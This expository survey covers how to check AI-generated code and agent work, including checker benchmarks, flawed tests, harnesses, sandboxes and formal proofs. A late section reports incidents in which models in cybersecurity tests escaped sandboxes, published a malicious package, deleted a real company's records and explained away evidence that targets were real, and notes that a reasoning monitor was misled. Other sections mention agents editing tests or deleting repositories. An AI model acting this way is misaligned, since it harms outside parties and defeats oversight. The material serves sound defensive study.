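Fuzzing remains useful where bugs do produce a visible failure. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months, a language-model tool found 45 and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments indicated an overlap of about 60% in what the tools could find. On either figure, many of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one tool, and Groß recommends using both.

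Some of the new bugs in Anthropic's study were in checkers that other software depends on. The Linux kernel lets users run small programs inside it once a component called the eBPF verifier has checked that they are safe. Claude found more than a hundred errors in the verifier's logic, according to Antipov. One of them, present since 2020, made the verifier accept a dangerous memory read that a local user could exploit to gain extra privileges. Claude also found several dozen type-safety errors in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory bugs. In one case, the compiler accepted a program that uses memory after releasing it.

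### How good AI-written checkers are

A developer without a checker can ask a model to write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 222 tasks that involve calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated environment, or fixing code. For each task, 19 models received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving it, and each wrote a program to pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 were correct, including many variations on a reference solution, and 3,427 were wrong, including 798 attempts to trick the checker.

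The main score, normalised balanced accuracy, is the percentage of correct solutions accepted plus the percentage of wrong ones rejected, minus 100, with both percentages averaged over tasks. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that guesses randomly, accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The score is roughly $t - f$ from the acceptance formula, in percentage points. The best model scored 62.1 and the worst 10.6. The last column of the table applies the acceptance formula to a generator that is right 20% of the time, assuming that its outputs resemble the hidden cases and that every wrong solution not rejected is accepted.

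| Model | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Score | Accepted outputs that are correct, at $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 78% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 33% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same score, but Sol's checkers are much better for a developer who wants to avoid accepting wrong outputs. The score weights false acceptances and false rejections equally, while the reliability of accepted outputs depends on the ratio $t/f$.

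All 19 models were worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. On tasks involving the state of an environment, their checkers accepted only 28% of correct solutions on average. In the detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case for their task, right or wrong. In a separate set of runs, about a third of the checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote did this. A checker that rejects everything gets full marks on wrong solutions without detecting anything, which partly explains the high figures in the third column.

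Such a checker is easy to write by accident. An agent needs only one valid solution, but a checker has to allow for all of them, and a single unjustified condition can exclude every one. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine correct solutions because each used that query. In a shopping task, the checker identified office items by keyword, but its list did not include headphones, so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

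Before submitting their checkers, the agents could test them on sample solutions of their own. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers to see why this had not helped. In eight cases, the agent's sample solutions happened to satisfy the checker's unjustified condition. In a task about repairing the web framework Django, the agent tested only repairs to one file and none that edited a different, permitted file. More tests of the same sort would not have exposed the problem. Testing wrong solutions would not have exposed it either, because a checker gives the same verdict whether it rejects a wrong solution for a good reason or a bad one.

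In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the checker without ever seeing it accept a complete solution. While writing a checker, agents could run code in the task environment only 20 times, including any runs used to explore the task. In one agent harness, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 4 of 127 tasks at low reasoning effort and on 77 at higher effort, and its overall score barely changed. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 checkers to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. They suggest saving some runs to test the final checker, tracing each of its conditions back to the task's instructions, and testing it on solutions that differ in ways the instructions allow. They have not measured how much this helps.

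Examples with known labels can improve AI-written checkers considerably. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with a set of short checks written by a model and runs them on outputs already labelled right or wrong. One model call diagnoses the faults from samples of the false acceptances and false rejections, and another revises the checks. The system repeats this for 20 rounds, choosing which version to revise next, and keeps the best set, which never had more than six checks. The measure is F1, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that are accepted.

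On a set of function-calling tasks, GPT-5.4's checks improved from 30.1 in the first version to 85.1 in the final version, the largest gain in the study. The gain disappeared when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same checks to outputs from a different generator, where both versions scored 49.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final checks for the same tasks still scored higher than its first, at 74.3 compared with 23.7.

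### Finding the defects in a checker

Researchers who build benchmarks make similar mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden checkers for 23 tasks in which agents repair old scientific software or build engineering and business programs from a specification. The researchers found 28 defects in their own benchmark. In 24 cases the checker rejected correct work, and in two it accepted wrong work. They had first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

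These counts don't show that false acceptances are rare. People may investigate when a strong model fails a task, but they have less reason to investigate a pass. Tests of a checker therefore have to include wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

The simplest test of a checker is to run it on a solution known to be correct, which would expose a checker that rejects everything. This test is less informative if the same program produced both the solution and the expected results, because the two will match even when the program is wrong. Liu and colleagues had such an error in the timing of an industrial controller, and found it only when three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. Their remedy is to work out some expected results by hand.

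A reference solution can also pass by using a method that the agent cannot use. Liu and colleagues therefore solved every case by the method their specification prescribed and recorded the remaining error. Four of their tolerances were stricter than the prescribed method could meet, and they deleted one case.

To check whether a checker accepts wrong solutions, testers run solutions known to be wrong. For the shop's checker, they could use the faulty sorting functions described earlier and a function that does nothing. One of the false acceptances Liu and colleagues reported came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, passing 12 was enough, so a program could get full marks even if the checker had proved one of its circuits wrong.

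The other was in a fluid-flow task, where the checker read the accuracy figure that the agent's program reported instead of calculating it from the program's results. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. The strongest models had written real simulations, but Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the scores demonstrated this ability, because the task did not require it.

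Mutation testing checks whether the test cases are thorough enough. The tester breaks one part of the checker, for example by removing the rule that no orders may go missing, and reruns all the cases. If no verdict changes, none of the cases depended on that rule. Yin and colleagues applied six checks, including mutation testing, to existing benchmarks before using their tasks. Another of the six reran each case from the same starting state to confirm that the verdict stayed the same. They discarded 45 of 267 tasks because of defects in the original materials. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

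Agreement among independent solutions can also reveal a defect in a test. Three models gave identical foreign-currency figures that differed from Liu and colleagues' reference. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement is only a reason to investigate, because in another case four solutions agreed on an area for a shape that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the expected answers had repaired a self-intersecting outline before measuring it, and the grading program had not.

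### Flawed tests in a public benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and for more than a year it was a standard measure of AI coding ability. A model receives the code and a description of an issue and must fix it. The checker runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version limited to the 484 issues that Epoch AI has validated on its own computers.

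OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 issues and removing the faulty ones. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). This rate does not apply to the full set, because the audit concentrated on issues that a model had trouble with, but those 82 issues still make up 16% of the set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score anyone could reach fairly would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

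In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for diagrams to show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. For one issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

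Models have been trained on some of the answers, and these flaws make that more serious. When tests demand details that are missing from the task, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 issues that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One Django issue required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

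OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the code. A maintainer would rarely reject a good fix to Pylint over the name of an internal function, but might well reject one that passes every test and is too convoluted to maintain. However, maintainers can disagree about such judgements, which are much harder to automate than tests.

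## Harnesses and sandboxes for AI agents

A test only helps if some program runs it on the right files and acts on the result. This is harder for an AI agent than for a single function, because an agent takes many steps and can change the computer it works on, including the tests. Two pieces of software handle this. The agent harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions, returns their results and decides when to accept the work. The test harness sets up a task, runs the agent under fixed conditions and records whether it passed. Both usually confine the agent's actions to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach and that engineers can reset after use.

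### One coding task from start to reset

Suppose the online shop's program drops the time zone when it saves an order, so that orders from Tokyo appear in the wrong place in the day's list. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) traces a similar bug through an agent's work. The test harness starts by creating a fresh sandbox with a copy of the shop's code, the bug report and the same version of every library the code depends on for each run. Otherwise, an update to a date library could make the same repair pass one day and fail the next, and files left over from an earlier attempt could help or hinder the new one.

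The agent harness then sends the model the bug report, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request inside the sandbox and adds the result to the text the model reads next. It also logs every call and result so engineers can later work out why a run failed or whether the agent did something it should not have.

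After a few of these turns, the agent edits the code that saves order times. The harness checks that the edited file still parses, then runs that file's tests, followed by the whole test suite. The edit passes that file's tests but breaks three others, because the code that reads saved times still expects the old format. The harness returns the three failures to the model, and the agent changes the reading code too. Once the suite passes and the agent says it has finished, the test harness copies the changed files to a clean sandbox and runs tests that were hidden from the agent. It then records the verdict and deletes both sandboxes.

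On a long task, the harness may need to return to an earlier point without starting over. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems for this. DeltaBox speeds up saving and restoring a sandbox by tracking changes to its files and to its running programs. Belayer restores the model's context to the same point as the sandbox. If the two don't match, the context may include an edit that the restored files lack, and the model will build on code that no longer exists.

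### What the sandbox keeps apart

A sandbox limits four kinds of access:

| | Available to the agent | Out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the code and the tools for the task | The original code, the hidden tests, the reference solution |
| Processes | Programs that the agent starts, with limits on time and memory | The checker, the harness, other agents' runs |
| Network | Nothing, or a short list of addresses | The rest of the internet, the company's internal services |
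| Credentials | None, or temporary ones with few permissions | Passwords, payment details, keys to live databases |

These limits depend on each other. An agent that finds a database password in a stray file can do a lot with it, but only if the network is open.

The checker and the hidden tests have to be outside the sandbox, or at least somewhere the agent can't read or change them. If the agent can edit the tests, a pass shows only that the code and the tests agree. If it can read them, it can write code that handles just those cases. Earlier work can also leave answers behind, which is partly why DSec, a sandbox system described by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, restricts files, network access and connections between programs.

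Zhang, Jia and colleagues distinguish three conditions that a program must meet for its verdicts to be meaningful. They wrote about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, but the conditions apply to any harness.

Execution reliability means that the check runs properly. If the test machine runs out of memory, the failure doesn't show whether the repair works, so a harness should record "the check did not finish" separately from "the repair is wrong". The training system AgentCPM-Explore discards runs whose outcome it cannot fairly attribute to the agent. Yin and colleagues found the opposite mistake in 35 benchmark tasks, where skipped tests counted as passes.

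Specification adequacy means that the check represents the task. If every order in a shop's tests comes from Tokyo, a fix that assigns Tokyo's time zone to every order will pass. The tests run as intended, but they don't cover orders from other time zones.

Verifier integrity means that the agent cannot tamper with the check or its evidence. Researchers built the Countdown-Code environment to study how models learn to exploit tests and checking code, which it deliberately lets them edit.

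A system can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, and each failure needs a different fix. Engineers may need to rerun the check, write better tests or tighten the isolation. A sandbox helps make checks reliable and prevent tampering, but it doesn't fix tests that fail to measure what the task requires.

### Guidance before acting, sensors after

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) divides the parts of a coding agent's harness into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which examine the result and help the agent correct it. Either can be computational, meaning it is an ordinary program that gives the same answer every time, or inferential, meaning it relies on an AI model to interpret text or code.

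| | Guides | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Setup scripts, tools that make standard code changes | Tests, type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspect code) |
| Inferential | Written coding conventions, how-to documents | Code review by an AI model |

An agent with sensors but no guides keeps repeating mistakes it then has to fix. If it has only guides, nobody finds out whether they worked. A sensor can also act as a guide, for example when a team writes linter messages that tell the agent how to repair the fault.

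A sensor's speed determines when it runs. Linters and fast tests take seconds or less, so they can run on every change. Slower checks, such as mutation testing or a broad review by a model, run after the team merges the change. When the same fault keeps appearing, the team adds a guide or a sensor for it.

According to the article, computational sensors reliably catch duplicate code, missing test coverage and breaches of a program's structure. Neither kind of sensor reliably catches an agent that has misdiagnosed a problem or misunderstood its instructions. To check whether the program does what its users need, most people who give agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests and some manual testing, which the article calls "not good enough yet". If a sensor never fires, the code may be good or the sensor may be useless, and the article does not explain how to tell which.

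*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends checking a harness with small tests of the agent's behaviour as well as large benchmarks. A drop in a benchmark score after a change to the harness doesn't reveal the cause. A behavioural test covers one action, such as whether the agent runs the validator after editing a build file, or searches the web when asked about today's weather. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, Mullen and Gunderman advise tracking pass rates over many runs and not blocking a change over one failure. For complex tasks with several good routes, they check the outcome rather than require a fixed sequence of tool calls.

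### Four places to put a check

These recommendations come from experience and include no measurements of how much each part helps. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 17 designs, each of which added checking to the same basic coding agent. The study used seven models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, where agents do practical jobs through a computer's command line. Without added checks, the agents succeeded 70.9% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 55.1% on Terminal-Bench.

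Agents seldom checked their work without a prompt. On Terminal-Bench, depending on the model, they ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files, before editing again or stopping. The 17 designs tried to change this at four points in a run:

- **Initial instructions.** The harness tells the agent at the start to run its finished work as a user would, inspect the output and fix any defects.
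- **Reminders.** The harness repeats the request during the work, either straight after an edit or a few turns later.
- **Completion gates.** When the agent tries to finish, the harness asks it to inspect or recheck its work, or rejects the work and tells the agent to continue.
- **Independent review.** A separate model, the critic, examines the work and reports problems, which the agent can then fix.

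The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the basic agent's.

| Place | Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
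| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Instructions and reminders cost little and sometimes save money. With reminders, agents wrote 14% to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench. They usually responded to a reminder by running a check, but often not the right one. In a document-layout task, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled but missed its own word substitutions that the task did not allow. In a task to speed up a database query, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that the new query gave the same results but missed the time limit.

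Gates that reject work are expensive because they don't tell the agent what is wrong. After a rejection phrased as a message from the user, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes. They also changed files in 86% to 96% of the rejected runs, although some of the work must have been correct already. The best gate, which rejected work early enough to leave time for repairs, gained about as much on SWE-bench Verified as the best review design, but at roughly one and a half times the cost.

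In independent review, the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less than a quarter as much per word of output as the two Qwen models it reviewed. It started without the agent's conversation in its context and could run its own checks in the same sandbox, but it was not allowed to change the agent's work. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the new program passed all of the agent's own tests. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL original wrote none, which broke the format of the records. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the final tests. The basic agent had declared success on the same task but failed.

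Two of the review designs gave the critic only the task and the agent's changes, and two added the full record of the run. The full record helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend leaving it out. Additional review on Terminal-Bench brought smaller gains. In the design they scaled up, one round by one critic gave 62.7% success at 47 cents per attempt, four rounds gave 66.1% at 77 cents, and four critics working in parallel gave 65.8% at 62 cents. Parallel critics cost less than repeated rounds because the agent revises its work once, using all the criticisms together.

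The comparison does not show why review works. The critic has a fresh context and is also a different model from the agent, and no design tests these differences separately. A fresh session of the agent's own model might do as well, or it might miss the same faults as the agent.

### When checking does harm

Some agents broke working solutions while checking them. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must set up a server that publishes a website from several branches of a code repository. The basic agent passed with both Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code. When instructed at the start to check its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost the script that publishes the site and failed to restore everything. After an early request to recheck, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test content to the live branches and left it there. A harness could prevent both failures by running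 such tests on a disposable copy of the sandbox.

Some models' average scores also fell. A gate that prompted agents to run checks lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points, and one that prompted them to inspect their changes lowered DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.2 points. Even independent review lowered some scores, though by no more than 3.4 points. These drops are examples of the trade-off in Dastidar's model, in which a needless repair can break a correct step.

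However, a single drop of this size is weak evidence. Each model made three attempts at each of about 30 tasks per benchmark, so chance alone can typically shift the difference between two conditions by up to about 7 points for one model and up to about 3 points for the average of all seven. By that measure, the gain from independent review on Terminal-Bench is well supported, but the ranking of the four review designs is not. Changing the after-edit reminder from a system message to a user message raised its average gain on Terminal-Bench from 3.5 to 5.4 points and lowered it on SWE-bench Verified from 3.6 to −0.3, which looks more like noise than a general effect of message type. Nearly all the designs share one baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate every gain.

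The choice of tasks also affects the measured gains. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, chosen for a spread of difficulty after a pilot with four of the models. For SWE-bench Verified, they began with 30 issues, spread evenly by how long people needed to fix them, then adjusted the set after seeing baseline results to include some issues with room for improvement and some that agents solved consistently. This selection makes gains and losses easier to see, but the figures don't estimate the gain on either full benchmark. If any runs that guided the selection also served as the baseline, some of the improvement would come from luck, because agents tend to do better on a second run of tasks chosen partly because they failed the first time.

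The four places differed most clearly on visual work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote 18 tasks, such as building a playable game, a spreadsheet and a simulated cloth that must settle after a hard shake. Human raters compared each result with the basic agent's, without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons a design won minus the percentage it lost. Initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2, and a request to recheck before finishing scored +2.7. The four review designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8.

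Critics that saw only the task and the changes did better here than critics that had the full record of the run. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result also helped, especially when it had the full record, where the score rose from 13.2 to 21.6. A game's code can run without errors even if the game is unpleasant to play, which may be why the coding agent's own checks added so little.

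### Checks that bind the agent

The critics in that comparison only gave advice, and the agent decided whether to follow it. Afoud and Wu argue that checks should be binding. They start from ReAct, the common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it decides it has finished. A ReAct agent that gets stuck has no way to report failure, so it continues until it runs out of time or money. A program that calls the agent receives either a plausible answer or nothing, and cannot determine whether the answer is sound.

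In VReAct, a proposed design, one component produces the work, another judges it, and an ordinary program enforces the verdict. Each check covers one level of the task, so a rejection indicates where the fault arose. In the time-zone example, the tests for one file check a single edit, the full suite checks the plan, and the test for the original bug checks the final result. When the first edit broke three tests elsewhere, the fault was in the plan, which had overlooked the code that reads saved times. The harness should therefore send the agent back to its plan, not just its last edit. The system returns an answer only if it has passed its checks. Each level allows a limited number of retries, and if they run out, the agent abstains and reports which check the work failed.

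Afoud and Wu use "gate" for a check written as an ordinary program, and "judge" for a question put to a model. They reserve "guard" for a rule that controls the loop without assessing whether anything is correct, such as one that refuses to repeat an identical tool call.

Afoud and Wu's pilot tested part of the design with a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) on five questions, each of which required linking four facts scattered among twenty paragraphs. Without checks, the agent never delivered an answer. It used all 12 permitted steps every time, and when Afoud and Wu removed the limit, it kept calling the same tool until the provider cut it off. With gates and guards, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The second round of runs exactly repeated the first, so this amounts to four questions out of five.

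Across the pilot, gates rejected 24 outputs and judges rejected three. Nine of these rejections led to a correction, and eight of the nine came from gates, which require no model calls. A correction means that the retry produced a different output that passed the checks, though that output could still be wrong. The versions with gates also had guards, whose rule against repeated calls may alone explain why those agents stopped getting stuck. Afoud and Wu plan to test gates and guards separately.

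Adding a planning step made the checked agent much worse. Only one of the twelve runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with twelve of the fifteen runs without one. Splitting a question into four parts left only three steps for each part, and an early mistake spoiled everything after it. In one run, a step of the plan was to find a person, but the next step treated the result as a region and searched for the explorer of its coast. Each result passed its own checks, but the pilot had no check on how the parts fitted together.

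The judges used the same model as the agent and added little. When asked to review plans, the judge rejected all five because none could guarantee what a search would find. Its only useful finding was an answer consisting of an unfilled placeholder, which all seven answer gates had passed. A new gate for that fault took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge during development to find faults, turning each recurring fault into a gate, and keeping judges in the finished system only for questions no program can decide.

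In 47 runs, no version of the agent delivered a wrong answer, so the pilot could not measure how often the checks would let one through. Informal trials with larger models suggest that this would become the main problem. Those models finished their runs without help but sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence did not support, and only the judge caught them.

### What a faulty sandbox costs

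This whole design depends on the sandbox being closed where its operators think it is. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, after Anthropic had reviewed its own records, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

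All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. None of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered. The models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is standard for such tests.

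*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the consequences. One model published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Another downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. In a third exercise, a model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.

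The logs made it possible to discover all this, but only slowly. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs with internet access, including the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away strong evidence that the internet was real and pursuing the exercise at the risk of harming others. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

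Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the behaviour. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A critic that reads an agent's own account of its work could be misled in the same way, which is another reason to base a check on what the agent did.

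Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The changes add several more:

- Sandboxes for cybersecurity tests have no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
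- Testers confirm the configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way round it.
- Instructions say which targets and actions are allowed. They give orders ("you should not access the internet") and don't make claims that may turn out to be false ("you do not have internet access").
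- A monitor watches each run and can stop it and alert a person.

The attempts to escape matter because even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. According to Anthropic, the OpenAI models got out of a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reviewed its own recent tests and found no such escape, but it found several configuration errors that models had exploited without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

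A sealed sandbox is unsuitable for agents that are meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It judged the real-world effects minimal and much less serious than those of the four earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

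Deleting a sandbox removes every file the agent changed, but it cannot undo a form submission on someone else's website. A safer option for tests is to record web pages in advance and replay them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe a system called Weblica that does this while keeping the pages interactive. Unlike a live website, replay also gives every run the same starting conditions. However, an artificial environment can become a poor guide to the real one. In one study Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite, agents that trained repeatedly against the same frozen simulator earned rising rewards while their performance outside it fell.

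## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code and mathematics

A test harness can only sample the possible inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. The proof is written in a precise logical language, in steps small enough for a computer to check one by one. Until recently, hardly anyone proved ordinary software correct, because such proofs took experts years to write, but AI models now write them much faster.

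### Proving that a function finds the largest order

Suppose the online shop wants the value of the day's largest order, and a model writes this function, where `a` is the list of values:

```
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] > m:
            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what the function may assume about its input, here that the list contains at least one value. The postcondition is what must be true of the result, here that `m` is at least as large as every value in the list and is itself in the list. If `m` didn't have to be in the list, a function that returned the day's total sales would pass.

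The loop is the hard part, because it can run any number of times. To cover every length at once, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program is about to test the loop's condition. A suitable invariant here is "`m` is the largest of the first `i` values". The proof then has four steps:

1. Before the loop, `i` is 1 and `m` is the first value, so the invariant is true.
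2. If the invariant is true before a pass, it is also true afterwards. The pass compares `m` with the next value, keeps the larger one and adds 1 to `i`.
3. The loop stops when `i` equals the length of the list. The invariant then covers the whole list, which gives the postcondition.
4. Each pass brings `i` one closer to the length of the list, so the loop does stop.

Suppose the model's first proof uses a weaker invariant, that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` values. The checker reports an error at the return statement and rejects the proof, because this invariant doesn't rule out a value of `m` that is missing from the list. The harness sends the error back, the model adds "and `m` is one of them" to the invariant, and the checker accepts the new proof. The first verdict was a false rejection, because the function was already correct.

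Other rejections expose real bugs. If the function started with `m = 0` and `i = 0`, it would pass any test with positive values, but on a day with only refunds of −5 and −2 it would return 0. No invariant can make that proof succeed, so the model has to change the function. The model could also get past the checker by deleting half of the postcondition, so the harness must prevent it from editing the specification.

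Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because if a model invents a step that makes no sense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### Proof assistants and solvers

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or model writes instructions for building a proof. The proof assistant expands them into a complete proof, which its kernel checks, as in LCF. These tools can express almost any mathematics.

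Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, leave most of the proof steps to a solver. The programmer writes the code with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The tool turns each claim, such as "this pass preserves the invariant", into a formula, and the solver searches for values that would make the claim false. If it proves that none exist, the claim holds.

For the function above, a Dafny user would need to supply little more than the invariant. But a solver can fail to prove a true claim, and the programmer then has to add intermediate assertions to guide it. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes these annotations as a barrier for developers without training in logic, and proposes a tool in which a language model adds them. Users of solver-based tools usually have to trust the solver and the program that translates code into formulas,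 both much larger than a proof kernel.

### Why Rice's theorem does not block this design

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out automatic checks of this kind. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as returning the largest value of every non-empty list. Under the theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

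Suppose a program $D$ could decide whether any given function returns the largest value in every list. For any program $Q$ and input $x$, we can write a function that runs $Q$ on $x$, ignores the result, and then returns the largest value in the list it was given. If $Q$ halts on $x$, the function is right for every list. If $Q$ runs forever, the function never returns. We could therefore use $D$ to determine whether $Q$ halts on $x$, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every $Q$ and $x$.

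Rice's theorem applies to a program that receives only code and must give the right verdict on all of it. A proof checker receives the code together with a proof, and only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The generator has to find the proof. Some correct programs have no proof in a given logic, and models will fail to find proofs for others, so the checker rejects both. The theorem therefore makes some false rejections unavoidable, but it doesn't require the checker to accept anything wrong.

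Linux's eBPF verifier checks small programs from their code alone, and it rejects some that are safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for BPF programs that come with a proof, as Necula and Lee's packet filters did. Keel's developers also proved that the checker is correct.

### What proofs used to cost

For years the standard examples of verified software were seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Kleppmann puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day of verification work per line of C. The seL4 project stresses that the proofs extend down to the binary code and cover the kernel's full behaviour, so they rule out many kinds of bug at once.

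CompCert is a C compiler. Under its main theorem, if compilation succeeds, the compiled program's observable behavior is always something the C program allows, unless the C program does something the language leaves undefined. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first verified version contained 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years.

CompCert's register allocation, the step that decides where the processor keeps each value, works much like a system built around an AI model. The allocator has no correctness proof, but a small validator that has been proved correct checks each of its results.

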